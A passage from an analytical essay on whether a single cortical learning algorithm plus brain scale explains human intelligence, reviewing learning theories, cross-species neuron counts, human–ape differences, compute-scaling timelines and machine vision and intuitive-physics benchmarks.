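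The rule also seems to conflict with Wright and colleagues' finding that some synapses in the motor cortex strengthen even if the receiving neuron never fires. If y represents the neuron's firing, it stays at zero and the rule predicts no change. O'Reilly could reply that y should represent local activity in the dendrite, but he would then have to show that errors still reach the right synapses.

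O'Reilly has implemented the account in a simulation program called Axon, whose neurons fire in pulses as real ones do. He writes that Axon has learned a wide range of tasks chosen for their relevance to cognition, but he reports no scores in his paper, so it is hard to compare with the other methods. The ImageNet result gives his account some indirect support, because Kerjan and colleagues trained their network by comparing two states and trace part of their technique to O'Reilly's 1996 paper.

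### The thousand brains theory

Hawkins avoids most of the credit assignment problem. In his thousand brains theory, every cortical column learns models of whole objects, even if its input comes from one fingertip or one small patch of the visual field. The column tracks where its sensor is on the object as the sensor moves. As a fingertip slides around a mug, it meets a smooth curve, then a rim, then a handle, and the column stores each of them with its location. Columns that receive input from different parts of the same object then vote on what it is. The theory is mainly about what columns compute, so it is closer to Mountcastle's claim than to Ng's.

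Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, report the first measured results from software based on the theory. Hawkins is one of the researchers, and the program is called Monty after Mountcastle. Monty stores an object as a list of points, each with a location, the direction the surface faces and features such as colour. To recognise an object, it keeps many hypotheses about what the object is and how it is turned, and updates each one after every movement:

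location: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + R⁻¹vₜ

evidence: eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + Δeₜ

Here vₜ is the sensor's movement, and R is the rotation that the hypothesis assigns to the object, so R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's coordinates. Evidence rises if the sensor finds what the model has stored at the new location. It can fall only if the shape is wrong, not the color, since mugs come in different colors. When two hypotheses are close, such as a mug and a soup can, Monty can move its sensor to where they differ most, which is where the mug's handle should be.

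Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. During training, Monty scanned each object in 14 orientations and received the object's name and orientation. It then identified 98.6% of the objects in familiar orientations, and 95.1% when the researchers added noise to its sensors. When they also used new orientations and made every surface the same blue, it still identified 73.1%, while guessing would be right about 1.3% of the time. This is impressive for so little training, though identifying 77 objects shown one at a time is much easier than classifying ImageNet's cluttered photographs.

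Monty learns by storing what it sensed at each location, which its designers call the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning. It doesn't need to send errors back through many layers, because the designers supplied much of what those layers would otherwise have to learn. Its sensors report depth, and ordinary program code calculates how surfaces curve and how objects rotate. According to the theory, neurons in every column do something similar, using cells like the grid cells that track an animal's location. The theory's supporters also point out that columns all over the cortex seem to send signals to movement regions. But Monty wasn't designed to imitate neurons in detail, so its results provide little evidence about whether columns work this way.

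The published work hasn't taken Monty beyond perception either. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes the aim of using the same module for every sense and at every level of abstraction, and Hawkins believes that people understand mathematics and society through the same kind of map. This part of the theory matters most for human intelligence, but it is still only a proposal. A mug's handle has a definite location, but it's unclear what location or movement would mean for an idea such as fairness.

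### O'Reilly's claim that only his account is sufficient

O'Reilly argues that an adequate theory must approximate a learning method known to be capable of human-level intelligence, run on circuits that the cortex and thalamus are known to have, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. In his view, only his theory meets all three requirements. He thinks backpropagation is the only method that qualifies under the first, because it trains large language models and nearly every other powerful network. He rules out Hebbian learning under the same requirement because there is no reason to expect it to train a network with many layers.

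Max and colleagues agree with O'Reilly that backpropagation is powerful, so this test doesn't separate their theories. It doesn't clearly exclude predictive coding either, because a predictive coding network has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet. Other rivals reject the test. Song and colleagues say that brains need fewer examples than backpropagation and forget less, so a theory that merely approximates backpropagation may miss these advantages. Leadholm and colleagues make a similar complaint, and add that much cortical processing passes through only a few stages, which would make Hebbian learning more plausible. These replies seem fair, because the success of backpropagation shows what works in computers, and evolution may have found something else.

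O'Reilly objects that predictive coding needs separate groups of neurons for predictions and errors, and separate routes between areas for each. He doubts that this separation could survive in the cortex, which is so densely connected, and he cites reviews that found no significant evidence of it. He also notes that in the standard version only errors travel upwards, although higher areas plainly contain neurons that represent what an animal is looking at.

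Max and colleagues' model addresses some of O'Reilly's objections, though they published it two months before his paper. They place the neurons that carry errors in the second and third layers and those that carry representations in the fifth, and each kind has its own connections to other areas. The two populations need to match only loosely. In simulations with up to five areas, the model learned about as well as backpropagation, while two rival models that calculate errors inside dendrites did worse on most tasks that spanned more than two areas. But the tests were small, such as balancing a pole and remembering a signal across a delay, and the simulations let error neurons signal negative values directly.

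They also object to theories that need separate phases, such as O'Reilly's, because their own model learns continuously. Even *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, which describes an earlier model with phases, recommends looking for teaching signals that don't depend on them. O'Reilly's answer is that rhythmic bursts to the pulvinar would create the phases automatically. Benna (2026) suggested at a conference that the same continuously active neurons may instead carry both predictions and errors, with oscillations helping to coordinate changes at the synapses.

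O'Reilly's account is unusually complete, since it extends from the mathematics to particular enzymes. But the chemical evidence comes from the hippocampus, and the speeds of the two enzymes are still partly conjectural. His claim that it is the only sufficient account is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

Experiments could rule out some of these proposals. Max and colleagues predict that noise in the second and third layers should disrupt learning much more than the same noise in the fifth, and that blocking the connections from those layers to the fifth should remove the fifth layer's teaching signal. If no group of cells mattered especially for learning, that would favour O'Reilly's account. Researchers could also repeat the experiment by Jang and colleagues on slices from V1 and the prefrontal cortex. The same result in both would support O'Reilly's account and would be some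 of the first direct evidence that distant areas share a learning rule.

### What the lack of an agreed algorithm implies

The disagreement is not strong evidence that the cortex lacks a single algorithm. Researchers have only recently become able to watch individual synapses change as an animal learns, so it isn't surprising that several theories still fit the data. Some of the theories are also more similar than they look. Song and colleagues note that if a predictive coding network changes its connections as soon as its activity begins to settle, the changes match those of backpropagation, but if the connections change after the activity has settled, the network follows prospective configuration. The dispute between these two theories may therefore be about when the cortex changes its connections.

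No one can yet cite a successful algorithm as evidence for the hypothesis. The equations of predictive coding and the temporal derivative account aren't specific to vision, so either could in principle train the whole cortex. But as with the algorithms that Saxe and colleagues tested, success in a computer doesn't show that the cortex uses either one.

The candidates may also cover only part of what the cortex learns. O'Reilly describes a second, faster kind of learning in the hippocampus and in the fifth-layer cells that carry signals out of the cortex. It can link events several seconds apart, while his main mechanism works within a fifth of a second. The simulations in *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) suggest that even ordinary error-driven learning needs synapses that stay changeable for a few seconds. If so, the two kinds of learning may need to be distinguished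 differently. Two cooperating mechanisms would fit the hypothesis only in Marblestone's looser sense.

The hypothesis's implications for AI depend heavily on which theory is right. If Song and colleagues or Hawkins are right, engineers may still be missing a method that would let machines learn from far fewer examples. If O'Reilly is right, engineers have had a close equivalent of the cortex's main learning method since backpropagation became widely known in 1986. In that case, finding the algorithm would have been an early step, followed by decades of other work.

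## What separates the human brain from other mammal brains

The candidate learning algorithms don't explain what is special about people. Predictive coding or O'Reilly's rule would work much the same way in a mouse, and much of the evidence for them comes from mice. If people and mice learn by the same method, something else must explain the difference in what they learn. According to premise 3 of the argument about mammal-level vision, the difference comes mainly from the size of the human cortex and the training it gets. Zador takes a similar view. He accepts that humans have some genes, and perhaps some cell types, found in no other animal, but points out that the same is true of every species.

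### Counting cortical neurons

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of adult men, with only 19% of them in the cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum. The study counted neurons in dissolved brain tissue, using a method developed by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent. Textbooks had long put the total at 100 billion. In 2007 Herculano-Houzel and Lent asked senior neuroscientists where that figure came from, and none could name an original source, according to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009).

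| Animal | Neurons in the cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | about 14 million | count |
| Cat | about 250 million | count |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | count of half of one brain, doubled |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion | estimate |
| Human | about 16 billion | average of several counts |

The mouse figure comes from a 2006 count by Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, and a rough calculation supports it. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain* averages published measurements to about 92,600 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex. A mouse's neocortex is roughly 120 cubic millimetres, which gives about 11 million neurons. The laboratory's totals should be somewhat higher because they usually include the hippocampus and some neighbouring structures.

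The human figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Individual brains ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion, though some of that spread comes from differences in method.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Brain size is a poor guide to neuron numbers because different groups of mammals build large brains differently. Herculano-Houzel found that brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N roughly as follows:

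rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

primates: M ∝ N^1.06

Rodent brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a tenfold increase in the number of neurons makes the brain about 35 times as heavy. In primates, the same increase makes it only about 11 times as heavy. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh 35 kilograms.

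She then used the primate rule, which she had worked out without any human data, to predict the number of neurons in a 1.5-kilogram primate brain. The rule gives 93 billion, close to the 86 billion that Azevedo and colleagues counted. She concluded that the human brain is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", which has a remarkable number of neurons but follows the same scaling rules as a monkey's. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that some other primates have a higher ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the brain's deeper structures than humans do.

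The prediction is much less accurate for the cortex alone. The rule gives 25 billion cortical neurons, but the count was 16 billion, over a third fewer. This error hardly matters when comparing people with mice, because their counts differ a thousandfold, but it matters more when comparing people with chimpanzees, where it is almost as large as the difference the rule is supposed to explain.

Herculano-Houzel's claim is also about primates, whereas premise 3 is about mammals in general. A mouse brain enlarged to human size by the rodent scaling rule would have only 2 billion cortical neurons. The difference between the rodent and primate rules may not matter to AI developers, who don't have to fit neurons into a skull. But a large neuron can have more synapses and combine more inputs than a small one, so rodent and primate brains may also differ in how their circuits work.

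A brain can follow the primate rule and still have unusual proportions. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that particular regions can grow or shrink relative to others without changing the relationship between a region's mass and its number of neurons. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, is the region most often proposed as specially enlarged in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats figures from the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who estimated that it makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's.

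More recent studies find a smaller difference or none. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) covers work by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues drew the region's borders differently and found that its share of the cortex was about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Even if they are right, the human cortex is mostly an enlarged ape cortex, at least in its proportions.

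### Elephants and whales

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that it also had three times as many neurons, or 257 billion. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that it would have fewer than a human brain, because she thought the number of neurons limits what an animal can do. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. Its cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons.

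She told Muehlhauser that the limit must therefore be the number of neurons in the cortex, as long as the cerebellum has enough to support it. This is reasonable, and in 2009 she had predicted that the elephant's cortex would have fewer neurons than a human's. But her group had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum tracks intelligence best, and elephants have far more neurons than humans in those two regions combined. The revised hypothesis needs to be tested on an animal that wasn't used to develop it.

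Some whales may have more neurons in the neocortex than humans do, but estimates differ about tenfold. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion, about twice the human number. They used stereology, counting the cells in small, systematically chosen samples of thin slices and scaling up. They concluded that the number of neurons can't explain why people are cleverer than whales. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had predicted about 3 billion for the same species.

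Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the dissolving method to a whale for the first time. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion. The lower count would put the minke whale level with macaques, baboons and elephants, and it is close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for other non-primate mammals predicts for a cortex of that size.

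They blame the higher figure on undersampling, since the earlier researchers had counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This explanation seems incomplete. The random error in a count of 200 cells is only about 1/√200, or 7%, so chance can't produce a fourfold difference. Sampling unusually dense parts of the cortex wouldn't explain it either, because the densest block that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues measured had 4,510 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the earlier total implies an average of about 11,300.

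The two methods may instead differ in which cells they count as neurons. The dissolving method identifies neurons with an antibody that sticks to a protein in their nuclei. If the antibody missed some neurons in whale tissue, they would be counted among the 133 billion other cells, where 10 billion misclassified neurons would go unnoticed. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their count of other cells roughly agrees with the earlier one, but this check isn't precise enough to rule out the problem.

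Although the low figure comes from a single animal, it still seems more likely because it matches the pattern in dozens of other species. Using both methods on the same whale could settle the matter. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* describes such a comparison in chimpanzee visual cortex, where the methods gave 658 and 695 million neurons.

If the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, then having many of them is not enough for human intelligence. If it has 3 billion, humans have more than any other animal counted so far. That would fit the idea that the number of neurons matters, but it wouldn't show that the number is the cause, because humans are also unusual in many other ways. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the number of synapses or the patterns of connection across these species.

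### Chimpanzees and people with half a cortex

A better test would compare a person and an ape with the same number of cortical neurons and a similar upbringing. The man who lost the left half of his cortex at age five offers something close to this comparison. He went on to get a college degree. If he started with an average number of cortical neurons, he had about 8 billion left, roughly as many as a chimpanzee.

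Several chimpanzees have grown up in human homes. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is badly suited to speech, so later researchers taught sign language instead. Their chimpanzees learned more than a hundred signs, but Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of one of the animals in 1979 and found no good evidence of grammar.

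Eric Lenneberg, who studied the biology of language, made a related argument in 1967. He described people with a rare form of dwarfism who learned to talk even though their brains were about the size of a chimpanzee's.

None of these comparisons is exact. The chimpanzee figure is an estimate, the man kept his whole cerebellum, and his brain had five years to develop before the operation. Still, they make it hard to believe that twice as many cortical neurons, plus a human upbringing, is all that separates a person from a chimpanzee. A defender of premise 3 could reply that evolution adapted the human brain's growth plan to a large cortex and a long childhood, and that this plan still works when much of the cortex is missing. This is plausible, but it would mean that evolution changed the plan as well as the size of the cortex.

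### Relational reasoning

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed in 2008 that the human mind differs from all other animal minds in how it handles relations. Many animals can learn to respond to a relation they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. In their view, only people can treat relations as abstract patterns in which different things play the same role. "Bird is to nest as dog is to kennel" makes sense to a person even though a nest looks nothing like a kennel.

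Much of their case consisted of showing that apparent counterexamples have simpler explanations. Baboons and pigeons can learn to tell a display of 16 identical icons from one of 16 different icons, but they might do so by measuring variety rather than by grasping "same" and "different". Measured in bits, the variety is 0 for 16 identical icons and log₂ 16, or 4, for 16 different ones. With two icons, the values are 0 and 1, which are harder to tell apart. Both species do get worse as the number of icons falls, whereas most people find two different icons as clearly "different" as sixteen.

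In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match identical pictures, spontaneously matched pairs of identical shapes with other identical pairs, and mismatched pairs with other mismatched pairs. Penn and colleagues could say that the crows were still matching the amount of variety in each pair, which is 0 for identical shapes and 1 for mismatched ones. A more convincing test would use roles that can't be told apart by variety, such as who is chasing and who is fleeing.

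The difference might also lie in something simpler than reasoning, such as memory for order. In 2023 Johan Lind and colleagues tried to teach bonobos to distinguish two coloured stimuli shown in one order from the same two in reverse. The bonobos failed after more than 2,000 trials, while people learned the task almost immediately. An animal that can't reliably remember which of two things came first would have great difficulty with sentences or recipes.

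In engineering terms, the ability that Penn and colleagues describe resembles variable binding, which a system with a cat's vision would probably lack.

### Language as a single small change

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued that the essential difference is an operation they call Merge. It combines two items into a new one, which it can then combine with another. For example, Merge can join "ate" to "fish", then join the result to "birds". Repeating this operation can build structures of unlimited depth.

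In one of their examples, "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", the word "instinctively" describes the swimming, although "fly" is closer to it. The listener has to find the main verb by its place in the structure of the sentence, because counting words to the nearest verb gives the wrong one.

Berwick and Chomsky think Merge appeared suddenly, probably within the last 200,000 years, after a small genetic change slightly rewired the brain. They suggest that the change may have completed a loop of fibres between Broca's area and the temporal lobe. If so, people differ from apes in kind, but a small change might be enough to produce that difference. Someone who rejects premise 3 for this reason could still believe that human-level AI is close to animal-level AI, because the developer would need only one more idea, which can be stated in a sentence.

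The sudden origin is the weakest part of this account. Bart de Boer and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a single mutation with an enormous benefit would spread easily once it occurred, but is very unlikely to occur. They concluded that a moderate number of mutations with moderate benefits is a more likely explanation. Merge also doesn't explain where the concepts that people combine come from, or how people learn what words mean.

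### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks people are distinctive mainly in how they learn from and cooperate with one another. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a reward after its container had moved, choosing the larger of two quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger or copying a solution.

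| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Correct on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Correct on social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and the chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to pull in a reward. The biggest difference came when an experimenter demonstrated how to get a reward out of something like a closed tube. Most children copied the demonstration, while the apes usually tried their own methods and failed.

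A simple theory of scale does not easily explain these results. The cortex has nearly all its neurons at birth, so the children had about twice as many cortical neurons as the chimpanzees, which on that theory should have helped with every kind of task. A supporter of scale can reply that most of the apes were considerably older and so had more practice with objects. By adulthood, people are far ahead on physical problems too.

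Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and others objected that the social tasks were unfair. The experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species, and the children also had a parent with them. These advantages could explain some of the gap, though probably not a twofold difference.

In 2012 Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons, far fewer than a chimpanzee. The chimpanzees beat the macaques at using tools and at spatial tasks, but not at any of the social tasks. The tests may be too easy or too focused on human skills to detect differences among other primates. A broader review cited by Herculano-Houzel found that absolute brain size predicts the general cognitive ability of non-human primates better than brain size relative to body size. Brain size therefore seems to matter,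 but not equally for every ability.

### Culture as the missing ingredient

If children are unusually good at learning from others, small differences between people and apes could grow into very large ones over many generations. Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, which lets each generation keep what the last one achieved. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction p of what it knows and then adds one new skill. The number of skills settles where losses equal gains, at

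K = 1 / (1 − p)

If p is 0.5, the group never has more than 2 skills. If p is 0.9, it reaches 10, and if p is 0.99, it reaches 100. Improving the copying from 90% to 99% therefore gives the group ten times as many skills, without making anyone better at inventing them.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that people depend on this inheritance far more than they realise. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably and ate a fern called nardoo, which is toxic unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without following all the steps and starved. They had normal human brains but lacked the knowledge needed to survive there.

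On this view, comparing civilisation with a troop of chimpanzees overstates the abilities of an isolated human, and much of the gap comes from training in the broad sense of premise 3. But the chimpanzees raised in human homes also had access to human culture, and they absorbed little of it. An AI system would still need whatever allows a child to absorb that culture.

### What recent genetic studies have found

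Evolution could have enlarged the human cortex with a fairly simple change. In the embryo, the cells that will give rise to cortical neurons first divide repeatedly into more cells like themselves. One extra round of division doubles the number of these cells, which would be enough to get from the chimpanzee's 8 billion cortical neurons to the human 16 billion. Ten extra rounds would be enough to get from the mouse's number of cortical neurons to the human number.

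Some evidence supports this kind of explanation. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites studies of lab-grown brain tissue in which one stage of the division cycle lasted about 17.5 hours in human cells and 12.8 in chimpanzee cells. It suggests that small changes in gene regulation may help explain the size of the human brain by prolonging growth before birth. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes much of the enlargement to growth after birth, because the human brain keeps growing at its fetal rate into early infancy.

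In 2025 Jing Liu, Debra Silver and colleagues replaced a stretch of regulatory DNA in mice with the human version, and the mice grew brains about 6.5% larger. The chimpanzee version differs from the human one by only a few letters. This is direct evidence that small genetic changes can enlarge a cortex, though a 6.5% increase is far smaller than a thousandfold one.

In 2023 Baptiste Libé-Philippot, Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues showed that the gene LRRC37B, which mice lack, makes some human cortical neurons harder to excite. The following year they reduced the activity of extra copies of another gene, SRGAP2, that only humans have. When they did this in human neurons and transplanted the cells into mice, the synapses matured much faster than usual. The extra copies therefore seem to be part of the reason human synapses take years to mature, which may give children longer to learn.

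In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared one region of the temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. All five species had largely the same types of cell, and only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans.

All this fits premise 3 fairly well. Evolution seems to have adjusted how many neurons there are, how easily they fire and how long they take to mature, and an engineer could treat each of these as a setting. But gene activity is poor evidence about wiring. If Berwick and Chomsky are right that one new connection made language possible, a study that compares the contents of cells could miss that connection.

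### How a difference in size can look like a difference in kind

In 2024 the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended a version of the scale hypothesis that takes the evidence for human uniqueness seriously. They argued that humans have a greater general capacity to process information, and that this is enough to produce abilities that look entirely new.

To see that "bird is to nest as dog is to kennel", for example, a thinker has to keep four items in mind, each in its own role. An animal that can hold only three items at once will fail every problem of this kind, however long it trains. An animal that can hold four could begin to solve them. An experimenter who tested only these two animals might conclude that the second had a new faculty.

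Herculano-Houzel similarly expects abilities to grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination. She thinks there may also be thresholds where a little more capacity makes a big difference. A gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a person about three times as many as a gorilla, but the second tripling may matter much more.

Thresholds could explain why chimpanzees lack grammar and perhaps why bonobos can't learn the order of two colours, but a threshold can be placed wherever the evidence requires. The theory would be more convincing if its supporters could predict how much capacity an ability needs, and then show that the animals with enough capacity have it. The man with half a cortex also remains a problem if capacity depends on the number of cortical neurons. It could instead depend on how neurons connect, but then a larger number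 of neurons would no longer be the explanation.

### How far scale alone would take a developer

Suppose that a developer has built a system that matches a mouse, and that the only thing it lacks is size. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons and the mouse's 14 million, a ratio of about 1,140, or just over ten doublings. Suppose also that the computation used to train the largest AI systems grows fivefold a year, close to the rate that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024. If the computation needed is proportional to the number of neurons, the wait in years is

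log(1,140) / log(5) ≈ 4.4

A larger network may also need more experience to train it. If the amount of experience grows in proportion to the number of neurons, total computation grows with the square of that number, and the wait doubles to 8.7 years. The same calculation for other animals gives:

| Starting point | Human neurons ÷ animal's | Wait if computation grows with neurons | Wait if it grows with their square |
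|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1,140 | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |
| Cat | 64 | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Chimpanzee | 2 | 5 months | 10 months |

Uncertainty about the neuron counts has little effect on these estimates. The first figure for the mouse falls to 4.1 years with the lowest human average, 10.2 billion neurons, and rises to 4.5 years with the highest, 21 billion. It grows by about eight months if each human neuron also has three times as many connections to train as a mouse's. The growth rate matters much more. If computation only doubled each year, getting from the mouse to the human level would take 10 years, or 20 in the squared version.

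The calculation assumes that scale is the only difference between human brains and those of other mammals, and the later rows make this doubtful. Few people would expect eight months of ordinary growth in computing to turn a machine with an elephant's abilities into one with a person's. If the higher count for the pilot whale is right, a machine with that whale's abilities would already have more than enough neurons to match a person.

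If something else is missing, such as a mechanism for binding roles or for learning from other people, the developer also has to find it. The search could happen while computing power grows, so the total wait would be roughly the longer of the two periods. A mechanism that took two years to find would add nothing to the 4.4 years from the mouse. If it took 20 years, the total wait would be about 20 years, and the difference in neuron numbers would hardly affect it.

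## What machine vision and its successors show

Developers have worked on machine vision for decades, so the history of AI partly tests the argument about mammal-level vision. Read most naturally, the argument implies that machines should have learned to see like an animal first and to reason like a person later, by much the same method at a larger scale. Whether that happened depends partly on how well machines can now see.

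### ImageNet and the monkey's visual cortex

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network failed to include the right category in its five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. To find out how well a person could do, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, studied the categories, which include more than 100 dog breeds, and labelled 1,500 pictures. His error was 5.1%. By the end of 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft had built a system with an error of 3.57%.

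The claim that machines had overtaken people therefore rested largely on one man's score on a test that rewards knowing dog breeds. The networks also had weaknesses that the test didn't reveal. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects from odd angles and in odd places, and the accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People usually called it a cat, but the networks tended to classify it by its texture, as an elephant. Much larger networks have since come closer to people. One that Google described in 2023 classified such images by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

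ImageNet also led to the best evidence that machine vision resembles animal vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT showed the same pictures to monkeys and to artificial networks. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, where cells respond to whole objects, and predicted each recorded response r from the activities a₁, a₂ and so on of a network's artificial neurons:

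r ≈ b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + …

The researchers chose the weights b using some of the pictures and tested the predictions on others. Networks that were better at categorising objects also better predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons. The best network explained about half of the variation that a perfect model could have, although the researchers had designed and trained it only to categorise objects.

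In *A Fruitful Reciprocity*, Yamins (2023) described a similar relationship in hearing, where networks that did better on an auditory task were also better at predicting responses to sound. He also listed the faults of the visual models of 2016, which lacked the brain's backward connections and spatial layout, learned by backpropagation, and needed millions of labelled photographs.

Researchers have since removed the need for labels. In one method, the network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two crops of the same photograph and different descriptions to different photographs. The two crops are like an animal's views of one scene from slightly different positions. A version from Yamins's laboratory outperformed the 2012 network, which had used labels.

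These results suggest that a shared goal can push a brain and a machine towards similar solutions. They don't show that the two learn by the same rule, because different rules can produce similar solutions, as Saxe and colleagues' five algorithms did. The link between accuracy and similarity to the brain also seems to fail at higher levels of performance. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that the newest networks were more accurate on ImageNet than earlier ones but worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which suggests that they process images in ways monkeys don't.

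### Visual tasks that young children pass

Most leading AI systems now accept pictures as well as text, and several groups have compared them with children. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions for *BabyVision* that need little language or knowledge. The questions involve, for example, tracing a tangled line to its end or counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%.

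On a short, 20-question version of the test, most of the systems did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school, with 20 in each age group, so the exact gap is uncertain. Gemini got 83.3% on one kind of line puzzle, where several other systems scored zero, but no system got more than 20.5% on counting blocks. Chen and colleagues think the systems turn pictures into something like words and lose details that are hard to describe, such as the path of a tangled line, which is easy to follow by eye.

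Two other studies from early 2026 had similar results. *KidVis* (2026) reports a substantial gap between 20 systems and children aged six and seven. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested systems on puzzles from primary schools in Zambia and India, and scores ranged from near chance to 78%. Folding, reflection and rotation were the hardest for the systems.

These scores went out of date quickly. In August 2026 Qwen, the group that builds Alibaba's AI models, reported 65.7% on BabyVision for a fairly small model, up from 28.9% for its predecessor. The score rose to 85.6% in a setting labelled "CI", which probably means the model could write and run code, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. These are the developer's own figures, and part of the gain may come from practice on this kind of puzzle, since Chen and colleagues had also shown how to collect similar puzzles for training.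 Even so, it would be rash to base an argument on machines continuing to fail such tests.

### Predicting physical events

Garrido and colleagues' network, V-JEPA, usually made larger prediction errors on impossible events than on possible ones, but most of its test scenes were simple. *IntPhys 2* (2025) used more realistic scenes, with moving cameras, shadows and objects that pass behind others. People were nearly perfect, while most models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

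A network might contain information about physics that its prediction errors don't reveal. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives the network's internal activity and tries to say whether an event was possible. The answers depend heavily on the probe:

- *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) got about 58% from V-JEPA 2, a later version, with simple probes. The same kind of probe could tell which of four visual styles a scene had about 98% of the time.
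- *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) got between 55% and 68% from a range of networks, including some that generate video.
- *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) got 78.4% from V-JEPA 2 with a more powerful probe that could compare moments in the video, but only 41.2% with a simple one.

The last figure is somewhat uncertain, because every score in that study's table is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests only 51 test cases. The random error in a score of 78% would then be about 6 points. A powerful probe may also learn some of the physics itself. But putting the frames in the wrong order cut the score by 23.5 points, so the probe was using what happened over time.

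Other tests give similar results. On 2,048 pairs of simulated events, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, about 55.6% after extra training on video, and 57.8% for a version that also learned from physical measurements taken over time.

A network can give the correct answer for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether a network's errors were concentrated at the place and time of the impossible event. In one pair of videos, the error there was higher for the impossible version, as it should be, but the average over the whole picture was lower. In another pair, the local error was lower but the average was higher, so the network passed the usual test because of something irrelevant elsewhere in the scene. The local and overall measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. One network trained on video from children's head cameras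 scored about 80% on whether objects move along continuous paths, but 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the relevant part of the picture. For a larger network, the local score was slightly higher than the overall one.

The networks also had very different amounts of experience. Xu and Cai's own network was trained on the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of children's video, counting repeats. The larger one was trained on 276.5 million clips, which would be more than 17 years of continuous video at two seconds each. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that networks may need something besides footage. Animals get more than visual data, since they can push an object and feel what happens.

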